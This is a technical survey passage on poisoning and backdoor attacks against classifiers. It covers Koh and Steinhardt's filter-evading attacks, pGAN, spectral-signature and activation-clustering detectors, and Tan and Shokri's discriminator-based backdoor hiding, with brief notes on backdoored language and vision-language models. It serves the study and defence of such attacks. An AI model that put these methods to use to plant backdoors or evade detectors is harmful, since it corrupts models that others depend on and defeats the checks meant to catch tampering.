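This attack is weak against the loss filter because it selects examples for their high loss. Koh and colleagues fixed this by borrowing the decoy parameters from the KKT attack and considering only examples that have low loss under the decoy. If the victim's model ends up near the decoy, the poisons will have low loss even though the model does badly on the test data. High loss is therefore not a reliable sign of poisoning. The loss check that Yang and colleagues had proposed the year before relied on high loss, although it scored examples during training rather than before it.

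### Some datasets are much harder to attack

Steinhardt and colleagues first used the bound to study an *oracle* defender, who knows the true class averages and applies the L2 and slab filters together. No real defender has this knowledge, so if an attack succeeds against the oracle, practical versions of the same defence are likely to be vulnerable too.

Two image datasets resisted the attacks well: the 1s and 7s from MNIST, and Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. Even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, no tested attack pushed test error above 4%. Subject to its approximations, the bound guaranteed that no attack could push error above 7% on the digits or 10% on Dogfish. The IMDB set of movie reviews was far more vulnerable. Poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised its error from 12% to 23%, again against the oracle.

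Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of irrelevant features. The IMDB data had 89,527 distinct words, and the digit images had 784 pixels. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another direction to move a poisoned point, while the distance between the two classes stays about the same. The digit classes are well separated, and an image that passes as a 1 cannot be very harmful.

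They then tested a defender without the oracle's knowledge, which had to estimate the class averages from poisoned data. With 30% poison, error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attack placed nearly all its poisons at one point, which moved a class average and so rotated the slab until the poisons fell inside it. With 5% poison or less, both datasets were still safe. By the same arithmetic as before, poisons equal to 30% of the clean data can move the average of one of two equally sized classes by up to 60% of the L2 filter's radius, compared with 10% when they equal 5% of the clean data.

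So an attacker with few poisons can barely change the averages, and can succeed only if the permitted region already contains harmful points. This is probably why the best-known results from 2018 concern text.

### Results on Enron and IMDB

Koh and colleagues report these test errors for a linear support vector machine, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data and filters that discard 5% of each class:

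| Dataset | Error without poisons | Error with poisons, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam detection) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive or negative review) | 12% | 29% |

The Enron training set in Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments had 4,137 emails, so poisoning at 3% adds about 124 poisons. A filter that discards 5% of the combined data removes about 213 emails, enough to include every poison. If the attack evades the filter, most of those 213 are legitimate, and the defender loses training data without stopping the attack.

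The 5% applies to each class separately, and about 30% of the Enron emails are spam. If an attacker labeled all 124 poisons as spam, that class would have roughly 1,365 examples, and the filter could discard only 68 of them. Even a perfect score would then leave almost half the poisons in place, though it could remove them all if they were in the larger class. A defender who uses a fixed quota therefore assumes that poisons make up a smaller share of every class than the quota does.

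The IMDB result of 29% is not directly comparable with the 23% from 2017, because the two studies gave the defender different advantages. In 2017 the defender knew the true class averages, and Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated the filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is far stricter than discarding 5%. The newer attacks therefore had an easier target in both respects, but they also had to evade three filters that the older attack did not face.

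### What the attacks were optimized against

All three attacks searched inside the region allowed by the L2 and slab filters. To pass the loss filter, an attacker can use decoy parameters to limit the poisons' loss in advance, as the min-max attack did. The influence attack had no decoy parameters, so it relied on the victim's model fitting a cluster of poisons. None of the attacks used the SVD or k-NN filters as constraints, and they evaded those filters through clustering alone.

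Strictly speaking, SVD and k-NN were held-out detectors, and the attacks evaded them. This is limited evidence of transfer, because Koh and colleagues chose to cluster the poisons based on their knowledge of how these filters work. Their results show that one set of poisons can defeat several known filters at once, so the attacker does not have to guess which of the five the defender will use. Whether poisons optimized against some filters tend to evade a filter the attack's designers had not considered remains untested by these results.

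Clustering also works only if the filter learns from the poisoned data. Paudice and colleagues' detector, described in the previous section, measures an example's distance to a trusted set. A thousand copies of a strange email are no closer to the trusted emails than one copy, so all of them would score as suspicious. An attacker could still add the distance to trusted examples as another constraint, but satisfying it would reduce the damage, whereas clustering defeats the ordinary k-NN filter without reducing the damage.

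### Attackers who know less, and defenders who adapt

The main experiments give the attacker the clean training data, the victim's training procedure and the test set. The attacker can therefore optimize the poisons on the same examples later used to measure the damage. Koh and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a defence should hold even against a well-informed attacker. They also found that attackers without the test data could still construct strong attacks. This is plausible for an attack on general accuracy, because the test and training examples come from the same distribution and the attacker can use some of the clean data in place of the test set.

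An attacker may find it harder to do without knowledge of the clean training data. In the KKT attack, the position of the poisons depends directly on g, the gradient of the loss on those data. An attacker who has only a similar dataset would solve a slightly wrong equation, and the victim's model would differ somewhat from the decoy, by an amount that depends on how well the substitute data match the original.

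The attacks also assume that the victim uses a linear model. The two-point theorem and the KKT attack both use the fact that, in a convex training problem, the model at which the pulls balance is the solution. This is not true of a neural network. Steinhardt and colleagues note that their bound also fails for neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the bound does not cover. Their algorithm could still suggest poisons for a neural network, but it would no longer bound how much more damage another attack could do.

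Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can backfire as a defense, even though it limits how far any one example can move the model. In a support vector machine, a poisoned example stops influencing training once the model matches its label by a large enough margin. Strong regularization keeps the weights small, so the model may never reach that margin on the poisoned examples, and they keep influencing it throughout training.

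Removing repeated examples would reduce 124 poisons to two if they were exact copies, but slight random changes to each copy are enough to defeat a search for duplicates. The argument behind the two-point theorem also works in reverse, so an attacker can scatter the poisons around each of the two points and the support vector machine will end up with the same weights, as long as each group keeps the same average and every poison still passes the filter and influences the weights. Randomly rounding word counts can produce such changes with no extra effort.

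A defender could respond by looking for groups of examples that are unusually close together. The attacker would then have to spread the poisons further apart, and at some distance the k-NN filter would start to detect them. The range of spacings that evades both filters depends on how tightly clean examples cluster. Ordinary email contains many near-identical messages, such as newsletters and automatic notifications, which a filter for dense groups would also remove.

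## pGAN: a generator trained against a discriminator and a classifier, 2019

pGAN, which Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a generator against two other neural networks. One is a discriminator, which learns during the attack to tell poisons from clean data, and the other is a classifier that stands in for the victim's model. The generator learns to output poisons that the discriminator classifies as clean and that also raise the classifier's loss. Once trained, it can output as many poisons as the attacker wants. Koh and colleagues' attacks need filters that the attacker can write down as formulas, and the fastest of them also need the victim to use a linear model. pGAN replaces those fixed filters with the discriminator and doesn't need the victim's model to be linear.

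Muñoz-González and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who controls the content and label of each poisoned example. An attacker who knows less can use a surrogate model as the classifier.

### The three networks

pGAN extends the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed as a way to produce realistic data. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into, say, an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train in alternation, so that the generator's images become harder to distinguish from real ones while the discriminator gets better at distinguishing them.

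pGAN adds a classifier and restricts the other two networks to the class whose label the poisons will carry:

- The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs a poison. The attacker fixes its label beforehand, for example "5".
- The discriminator D takes an example and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is clean. It compares poisons only with clean examples that have the same label, so a poison labeled "5" has to pass as a 5.
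- The classifier C (the letter no longer stands for the clean data) learns the victim's task from a mixture of poisons and clean examples of every class. The share of poisons in this mixture is λ.

### The objective

Two quantities connect the networks. The first measures how well the discriminator separates poisons from clean data:

V = average of log D(x) over clean examples of the poisoned class + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over poisons.

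The second is the classifier's training loss with its sign reversed:

W = −[λ × average loss on poisons + (1 − λ) × average loss on clean examples].

The full problem is

min over G, max over D and C, of αV + (1 − α)W.

D appears only in V and C only in W, so the two networks train independently of each other. For the classifier, maximizing W is the same as ordinary training. Only the generator trades off the two terms. It lowers V by making poisons look clean and lowers W by making them hard to classify as labeled, and the stealth weight α sets the balance.

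At α = 1 the classifier has no effect on the generator, and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN for one class. A perfectly trained generator would output new, normal-looking 5s. At α = 0 the discriminator has no effect, and the poisons are limited only by the range of pixel values that the generator's last layer can produce. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this case as an approximation to the earlier attacks that ignored detection.

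### What an ideal discriminator measures

If the discriminator is as good as possible, V measures how different the poisons are from clean data. Let f(x) be the probability density of clean examples in the poisoned class and q(x) the density of poisons. At each point x, the discriminator's output D contributes

f(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D)

to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives f(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), so the best output is

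D\*(x) = f(x) / (f(x) + q(x)).

This is 1/2 wherever clean examples and poisons are equally common. It approaches 0 where poisons are much more common.

Now write m(x) for the average of the two densities, so that f + q = 2m. With the best discriminator, V becomes

V = average of log(f / 2m) over clean data + average of log(q / 2m) over poisons.

Each 2 contributes −log 2, and together they give −log 4. What remains is a sum of two *Kullback–Leibler divergences*. KL(f‖m) is the average of log(f/m) over examples drawn from f, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Half the sum of KL(f‖m) and KL(q‖m) is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, or JSD, so

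V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(f, q).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result for ordinary GANs, and it also holds for pGAN because V has the same form. With natural logarithms, V ranges from −1.39, when poisons are distributed exactly like clean examples, to 0, when the two distributions do not overlap.

The JSD also limits any filter that judges examples one at a time, because the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of 2 × JSD. If the generator reduced the JSD to 0.005, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1, so a filter that flagged 5% of clean examples could flag at most 15% of the poisons. This bound is the main theoretical advantage of training against a discriminator instead of a list of known filters.

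In practice the guarantee is weak, because no one has an ideal discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a generator whose input has fewer random numbers than an image has pixels can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of all possible images. pGAN's image generator turns 100 random numbers into 784 pixels, so its outputs form a set of at most 100 dimensions. If real digits also occupy a lower-dimensional set, and the two sets do not line up exactly, some discriminator can separate them perfectly and the JSD is at its maximum, however realistic the images look.

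Arjovsky and Bottou checked this by training an ordinary GAN, freezing its generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. That GAN was not trained to do damage, so even poisons made at α = 1 could be detectable in principle. To train such a discriminator, however, a defender would need known poisons from the same generator or a very similar one.

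A perfect discriminator would also be useless to the attacker, because its output would be flat around every poison and the generator could not learn which small change would help. pGAN therefore needs a discriminator that is good but imperfect, so a low V shows only that this discriminator could not separate the poisons from clean data.

### Loss on the poisons as a stand-in for damage

An attacker targeting general accuracy wants the victim to make errors on clean test data, but W contains no test data. With the classifier held fixed, the generator can lower W only by raising the loss on the poisons themselves.

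With this substitution, the attack takes little compute. Changing a poison affects W directly, by changing the loss on that poison, and indirectly, by changing what the classifier learns. But if the classifier has already minimized its training loss, a tiny change in its parameters leaves that loss unchanged to first order, so the indirect effect disappears. An ordinary gradient, with the classifier held fixed, is therefore enough to train the generator. If the objective were loss on clean validation data, the direct effect would be zero and all of the damage would come through retraining, which is why the back-gradient method has to trace each poison's influence backwards through the training run.

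The drawback is that a poison can have a high loss and do no harm, because the loss is highest where clean data outnumber the poisons. Suppose a certain kind of image could be a 3 or a 5, and all the clean examples of it are 3s. If these outnumber poisons labeled "5" by nine to one, an ideal classifier gives the label "5" a probability of 0.1. Each poison then has a loss of 2.3, but the classifier still classifies the image as a 3. If poisons outnumber the clean 3s by two to one, the probability rises to 0.67 and the classifier misclassifies every such 3, but the loss on each poison is only 0.4.

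Raising the training loss can still push poisons towards the other class, where they conflict with clean examples, and enough of them will move the decision boundary. But the loss is only loosely connected to this shift. The generator maximizes the same training loss that the classifier minimizes, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' min-max attack, and Lu and colleagues later objected that this loss does not necessarily reflect the effect on test data.

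### Why a small λ blunts the attack

λ is a setting of the attack, and it can differ from the share of poisons that the attacker eventually submits. In the objective, the loss on poisons has a weight of (1 − α)λ, while V has a weight of α. A small λ therefore shifts the generator's effort towards stealth even if α stays the same.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on images of 3s and 5s with α = 0.2, injecting 20% poisons each time. They varied λ from 10% to 100% of the poisoned class's share of the training data, which is about 0.47, so λ ran from roughly 0.05 to 0.47. Evasion accounts for 84% of the combined weight on V and the poisons' loss at the low end (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.047)) and 35% at the high end. Generators trained with a small λ did less damage, as these weights would suggest. Damage was slightly lower at 100% than at 90%, and the main experiments used 90%. Muñoz-González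 and colleagues recommend a large λ even to an attacker who expects to inject only a few poisons.

### The training loop

In the image experiments, each round of training has three parts:

1. Update the discriminator four times, each time on a new batch of poisons and clean examples from the poisoned class.
2. Update the classifier four times, each time on a new batch of poisons and clean examples from all classes.
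3. Update the generator once, holding the other two networks fixed.

Updating the discriminator and classifier more often than the generator keeps them close to their best response to the current generator. Training an ordinary GAN can stop when the discriminator does no better than guessing, but pGAN's poisons are supposed to differ from clean data, so its discriminator should stay above 50% accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead look for a point where no small change to any one of the three networks would improve it. They also used common ways to stabilize GAN training, such as randomly switching off units and setting the discriminator's target for clean examples slightly below 1.

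Anyone reimplementing pGAN has to resolve some inconsistencies between the published pseudocode and the equations. The discriminator's step raises

log D(x) + log D(G(z)),

where V has log(1 − D(G(z))) as the second term. Followed literally, the step would train the discriminator to output 1 for poisons and clean examples alike, and the generator would learn nothing from it about stealth. This is almost certainly a misprint. Goodfellow and colleagues print the correct version in their own algorithm, and pGAN's poisons did match the clean distribution at α = 1 in a test described below.

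The generator's step has a less obvious discrepancy. It lowers

α log(1 − D(G(z))) − (1 − α) × loss on the poison,

which omits the factor λ from the second term. This changes the meaning of α. For the 3s and 5s, λ was about 0.42 in the main experiments, which gives the following shares of the weight to evasion:

| α | Evasion's share, from the objective | Evasion's share, from the printed step |
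|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |

At the same α, a reimplementation that follows the equations will therefore produce milder poisons than one that follows the pseudocode. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks in the λ experiment to small gradients from W. That explanation fits the objective, but under the step printed in the pseudocode, λ could influence the generator only through what the classifier had learned.

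In pGAN's objective and pseudocode, the generator lowers log(1 − D(G(z))), but according to the paper's text, it raised log D(G(z)) in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested this change because the original version gives a weak signal early in training. Suppose the discriminator gives a poison a 1% chance of being clean. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's score, before the score is converted into a probability, has a size of 0.01 in the original version and 0.99 in the alternative. The alternative therefore puts the strongest pressure towards stealth on the most obvious poisons. With the original version, that pressure would nearly vanish for those poisons, and the classifier's loss could move them further from the clean data.

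### Two overlapping clouds

Muñoz-González and colleagues first illustrated pGAN with two-dimensional points. They drew 500 green and 500 blue points from two slightly overlapping normal distributions, and trained generators to produce poisons labeled green. The classifier was logistic regression, and λ was 0.8.

At α = 1 the poisons covered the same region as the green points. As α fell, they moved towards the area where green and blue overlap. At α = 0.2 most were still close enough to clean green points not to count as outliers. At α = 0 they were far from both the green points and the overlap. Optimized poisons had moved away from the data in the same way in Paudice and colleagues' experiments, which also used a linear classifier. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that the results would be very different with a non-linear classifier.

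To measure the damage, they trained a new classifier, without a filter, on 20 clean points per class and eight poisons, equal to 20% of the clean data. The poisons made at α = 0 shifted the boundary a lot, but those made with any weight on stealth had little effect. With two features, a simple boundary and well-separated classes, there are few places where a point can look green and still do harm. pGAN did better on image data, which have many more dimensions.

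### Digits and shoes

The main experiments used two pairs of similar classes. Muñoz-González and colleagues took the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and labeled the poisons "5". They also took sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format, and labeled those poisons "ankle boot". All the networks were fully connected, and the victim's model had the same architecture as the attacker's classifier.

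The pGAN experiments used five generators for each value of α (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Each generator had ten trials at each poison fraction, with different random splits of the data, so every point on the graphs averages 50 trials. In each trial the defender had 500 trusted examples per class for a filter and another 500 per class for training the victim's model. The filter was a version of Paudice and colleagues' distance detector, with 20 trusted reference examples per class and a threshold that kept about 95% of clean data.

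The poisons replaced clean examples of the class whose label they carried, which kept the two classes equal in size. The poison fraction is a share of the whole training set, so it understates the attacker's share of the poisoned class. At the highest setting, 40%, the victim's 1,000 training examples consisted of 500 real 3s, 100 real 5s and 400 poisons labeled as 5s, which means 80% of the examples labeled 5 were poisons.

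At that setting and α = 0.1, the average test error on MNIST rose from 2.5% to more than 12%, despite the filter. Larger values of α did less damage. On Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.1 was again the most harmful setting. The attack had less effect there overall, even though the classifier's error without poisons was higher (4.75%). Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on both the shape of the classes and how well a model can separate them.

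Some of the damage may come from the missing 5s, since the poisons replaced 400 real ones at the highest setting. Generators trained at α = 0.9, whose outputs resemble those of an ordinary GAN, replaced just as many real images but raised the error less, so the content of the poisons mattered. This comparison does not completely separate the effect of that content from the effect of the missing 5s, because a passable imitation of a 5 partly makes up for a missing real one.

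The poisons made at α = 0.3 show how an image can be both harmful and plausible. Many of the fake 5s shared most of their strokes with real 5s and differed only in the upper part, where they resembled a 3. Others were recognizable 5s with some features of a 3. The fake ankle boots looked like high-top sneakers or low ankle boots, and some real images in the dataset are just as hard to classify. A person checking the labels could reasonably accept many of these images, but this is an impression from samples, and Muñoz-González and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

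### A specific error in a ten-class model

An attacker may want a classifier to make one particular mistake rather than lose accuracy in general. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a classifier for all ten digits read 3s as 5s. They trained pGAN with α = 0.1 and a surrogate that classified only those two digits, then put the poisons into the 10,000-example training set of a ten-class model.

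With 4% of the training data poisoned, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. The model's overall error rose only slightly, because about a tenth of the test images are 3s and misclassifying another 12% of them adds only about 1.2 percentage points. A defender who monitored overall accuracy might accept the model, but a table of errors by class would reveal the problem.

The 4% also amounts to 400 poisons, which is a lot compared with the roughly 900 5s in a random sample of 10,000 MNIST images. Still, the result shows that the poisons can work on a model whose task differs from the surrogate's, as long as both models have to separate the same two classes.

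### Comparison with label flipping

Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare pGAN with earlier bilevel attacks, which would have taken too much computation on networks and datasets of this size. It is therefore unclear how much less damage pGAN does because it uses loss on the poisons as its objective.

They compared it instead with a form of label flipping meant to be hard to detect. For each class they computed an average image, then switched the labels of the examples in one class that were closest to the other class's average. On the 3s and 5s, pGAN with α = 0.1 raised the test error more than label flipping did. Label flipping increased errors in both directions, while pGAN increased only false positives, here 3s classified as 5s. If all of the additional errors in the 40% experiment were false positives, the poisoned model misclassified about 18% more of the 3s than the clean one.

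In this comparison, pGAN beat one cautious form of label flipping. Flipping the examples nearest the other class makes the attack harder to detect but less damaging, because those examples were already close to the boundary. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected unrestricted flipping to be easier to detect than pGAN and, without a defence, to do more damage, but they did not test it. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) later presented this expectation as a finding in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. Testing random flipping against the same filter would have been useful, because randomly flipped examples survived filtering better than optimized poisons in Paudice and colleagues' experiments on email.

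### More training data

pGAN did less damage to models with more training data. Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the share of poisons at 20% and increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using generators with α = 0.1. The gap in error between poisoned and clean models narrowed, even though the number of poisons grew from 200 to 2,000. They attribute this to training becoming more stable as data accumulate, and argue that targeted attacks and backdoors could remain effective on large datasets.

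The main results come from the small end of this range, so an increase in error of almost 10 percentage points on 1,000 examples is a poor guide to how the same share of poisons would affect a model trained on the full dataset.

### How much evasion the lost damage bought

The paper's introduction describes a trade-off in which cautious poisons do little damage, while a filter can remove most of the poisons from an attack that is too aggressive. The image experiments support the claim about cautious poisons. To test the claim about aggressive attacks, Muñoz-González and colleagues counted how many images of 3s and 5s the filter rejected at two thresholds, which on average discarded 5% and 10% of the clean images, as intended. For every α of 0.1 or more, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean images. Even at α = 0, with no pressure towards stealth, it rejected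 few poisons.

This filter removed poisons made at α = 0.1 less often than clean data, and raising α to 0.9 reduced the damage they did without usefully improving evasion. Filtering would therefore slightly increase the proportion of poisons in the data. For example, if the filter removed 5% of 600 clean images and 3% of 400 poisons, the poison fraction would rise from 40% to 40.5%.

Muñoz-González and colleagues offer two explanations. At α = 0, the poisons may benefit from the similarity between the classes, since an image that looks like a 3 is still fairly close to the 5s. At higher α, they suggest that the generator neglects the unusual forms of a digit and produces "conservative" images, whereas the clean data include odd handwriting, which the filter flags.

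The change to the generator's objective may contribute to this. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, with an ideal discriminator, a step that raises log D(G(z)) follows the gradient of

KL(q‖f) − 2 × JSD(f, q),

whereas the original version follows the gradient of 2 × JSD(f, q). KL(q‖f) becomes very large if the generator outputs images where clean data are almost absent, but it charges little for leaving out some kinds of clean image altogether. A generator trained this way tends to produce typical examples and omit unusual ones. In pGAN the classifier's loss pulls against this tendency, so the theorem gives a plausible reason for the conservative poisons rather than a proof.

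A distance filter is especially poor at catching such images. The average squared distance between two random members of a class is twice the class's total variance, while the average squared distance from a random member to the class mean equals that variance. An image near the mean is therefore typically about 71% as far from other examples as they are from one another. The filter flags only examples that are too far away, so it passes images that are unusually close to the others. A defender could also look for poisons that are too close, or for a class that varies less than its trusted examples, but Muñoz-González and colleagues tested neither method.

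The filter counts as a held-out detector because the attack never used its scores or threshold. But it is only one detector, with 20 reference images per class, and it was applied to pairs of classes chosen from the most easily confused. Since the filter could barely detect poisons made without regard for stealth, its failure at higher α is weak evidence of whether the discriminator helped. A fairer test would need a detector that catches most of the poisons at α = 0 and fewer as α increases.

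Detectors that examine something other than distance might provide a defense. A filter that removes high-loss examples is an obvious candidate because W rewards high loss on the poisons, but Lu and colleagues later found that such a filter hardly reduced pGAN's damage on MNIST. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had more success on CIFAR-10 with a detector that itself uses GANs, tested on poisons made at α = 0.5.

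## Hiding backdoors in a network's internal representations, 2019 to 2023

pGAN's discriminator compares images, but a backdoor may leave little to find in an image. The poison can be an ordinary photograph with one altered pixel and the wrong label. In 2018 defenders turned instead to *latent representations*, the values a network computes for an input in one of its hidden layers. Attackers responded by making the latent representations of poisons resemble those of clean data.

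### From pixels to hidden layers

The two best-known detectors of this kind come from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). Both work without a trusted set. They train a network on the untrusted data and then examine how it represents each training example.

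Chen and colleagues put a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of MNIST digits and labeled each poisoned digit as the next one up. They poisoned 10% of each class, then used clustering to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. They sorted 58.6% of the images correctly when they clustered raw pixels, and 99.97% when they clustered activations from the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues also ran their method directly on CIFAR-10 images and found the signal too weak to detect.

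Images of the same class differ in so many pixels that a small trigger is hard to detect among those differences. But during training, the trigger predicts the label very well. To classify a plane with a grey pixel as a bird, the network has to give that pixel enough influence to outweigh everything that looks like a plane. The hidden layers therefore tend to amplify the trigger.

*Spectral signatures* looks for this amplified signal in one class at a time:

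1. Train a network on all the data and record the latent representation of every example with a given label.
2. Subtract the average representation, and find the direction v in which the results vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its position along v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects, and retrain from scratch.

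If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average representations of poisons and clean examples differ by a vector Δ, that difference adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. When Δ is large enough, this direction dominates and v lines up with it. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires a larger gap when poisons are rare: about 11σ if they make up 5% of the class, and 35σ if they make up 0.5%. The method can still work below that limit. Koh and colleagues' SVD filter also used the main directions of variation, but flagged examples far away from them. Here the poisons cause the largest variation, so the filter flags examples far along it.

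In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, with poisons equal to 5% or 10% of the target class's clean images, the filter missed at most ten poisons. It did worst where the backdoor was weakest. In one run, the backdoor worked on only 74% of triggered test images and the filter missed 57 of 250 poisons, but those were too few to keep the backdoor working after retraining.

*Activation clustering* reduces the last hidden layer's activations to about ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster and then use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the new network mostly gives them the label they already carry, they are probably clean. If it mostly assigns them to another class, they are probably poisons made from examples of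 that class. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade detection, because the poisons would have to produce the right activations in a network that someone else designs and trains.

### A discriminator for the hidden layer

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training as well as data. Their attacker adds a second term to the network's ordinary loss:

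L(f(x), y) + λ L_rep(z(x)).

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, z(x) is its latent representation of the input, and L_rep penalizes differences between the representations of clean and triggered inputs. λ is the weight on this penalty.

The first version of Tan and Shokri's attack targets a single defence. That defence reconstructs the trigger, measures each neuron's average activation with and without it, and deletes the neurons with the largest differences. Tan and Shokri ran the defence on their own poisoned network to learn which neurons it would delete. They then retrained the network to multiply those neurons' activations by a small factor k, such as 0.00001, while keeping its other activations unchanged. The differences in those neurons' averages shrink by the same factor, so the defence deletes other neurons first.

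They show this version working on the image-recognition network DenseNet, trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Pruning removed an ordinary backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 8%. In the modified network, pruning deleted useful neurons, so accuracy collapsed while the backdoor's success rate rose. Pruning failed even against the ordinary backdoor in two of their four combinations of network and dataset, and they left those out.

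The general version replaces the tailored penalty with a discriminator D, which receives the latent representation H(x) and estimates whether the input contains the trigger. The two networks train against each other:

- the classifier minimizes L(f(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x));
- the discriminator minimizes L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

B(x) is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and L_D is the discriminator's error. Unlike pGAN, this attack has no generator, so the poisoned images stay the same and only the network's representation of them changes. Tan and Shokri set λ between 10 and 50, which corresponds to a stealth weight of 0.91 to 0.98 if the whole classification loss counts as the damage term.

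As with pGAN, the attacker can remove only the differences that an imperfect discriminator finds. The attack's published architecture passes a single output through a softmax, which would always return 1, so the actual implementation presumably used a sigmoid.

The trigger was a white 4 × 4 square in the corner of 5% of training images. Because all the poisoned images had the same label, they made up 31% of the images with that label in CIFAR-10 and 46% in GTSRB. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after filtering and retraining, meaning the share of triggered test images that the network classifies as the attacker wants. VGG is another standard image network.

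| Network and dataset | Spectral filter, ordinary attack | Spectral filter, with discriminator | Clustering, ordinary attack | Clustering, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

For VGG on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter did little better than chance, removing 53% of the poisons while discarding about 46% of the images with the target label. In the other three cases, it removed a smaller share of the poisons than random deletion would have, so filtering increased the poison fraction.

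The clustering results varied more. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of poisons from clean images and 0 means chance, the score for VGG fell from 0.998 to 0.0006 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.997 to 0.64 on GTSRB. The backdoor still worked 74% of the time after the defender removed the cluster with more poisons, because enough poisons remained in the other cluster.

Tan and Shokri also pruned the VGG network trained with the discriminator on CIFAR-10. Pruning eventually removed the backdoor, but by then accuracy had fallen to 20% (guessing gives 10%). This network resisted pruning less well than the one built specifically to resist it, and it needed 1,000 rounds of training, compared with 30 to evade the two filters.

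### Whose network computes the representations?

These results depend on an unusual setup in which the defender can filter the training data but computes the representations with the attacker's finished network. In the original procedures, the defender trains that network. Tan and Shokri's poisoned images are the same in both attacks, so a defender who trained a new network on them would face the ordinary attack, and the spectral filter cut that attack's success rate to 1.5% or less.

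The network retrained after filtering learned its backdoor from the poisons the filter had missed, apparently without a discriminator to hide it. Filtering again with that network might well have found those poisons, but Tan and Shokri did not try this.

A later experiment supports this reading. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence that separates the features of poisons from those of clean images during training. When the attacker optimized poisons to have features resembling clean ones, the backdoor succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it. The paper's explanation is that stealth enforced by a special loss is hard to transfer to a model trained without that loss.

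An attacker who supplies a finished model has no such problem, so Tan and Shokri's method is best understood as a way to make a poisoned model look harmless rather than to get poisoned data past someone who trains their own model.

### Does the stealth transfer?

Tan and Shokri warn that a penalty designed for one defence may not transfer to others, and offer the discriminator as the general solution. They report results for the pruning-specific network only against pruning, so they did not test this warning. The network might have done better against other defences than they expected, because shrinking the neurons that respond most to the trigger also shrinks the gap that the spectral signatures defence relies on.

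Training against the discriminator let the backdoor evade three defences whose scores were never used in training, so these detectors were strictly held out. But all three look for differences between clean and triggered inputs in a late hidden layer, and the network had been trained to remove such differences. The result is good evidence that the attack does not depend on a particular statistic. A detector that compares several layers, or examines the parameters, would be a harder test.

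Other experiments show that a general penalty can also be the weaker choice. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors in language models that use a small draft model to propose text, which the main model accepts or rejects. A trigger makes the main model reject more proposals. Without a penalty, the backdoor always worked and the detector's AUC was 0.953. Penalizing the triggered model for departing from clean behaviour reduced the AUC, but also sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate. Penalizing it for departing from the draft model, which is much closer to what the detector measures, reduced the AUC to 0.557 while the backdoor still worked 92% of the time.

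Attackers who know how the detector works still can't always evade it. In *Assimilation Matters* (2025), the attacker trained backdoored vision-language models with a penalty on the feature similarity that the detector looks for. The backdoors remained effective, but with a penalty weight of 1 the detector still identified 97.5% of the poisoned models.

### Training the trigger too

In 2021 Doan, Lao and Li, in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, made the trigger itself part of the optimization. Their generator g takes an image x and outputs faint noise to add to it, so the triggered image is x + g(x). They capped the change to each pixel value at 0.01. The classifier trains on clean and triggered images, while the generator minimizes

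loss on the attacker's label + R(clean representations, triggered representations).

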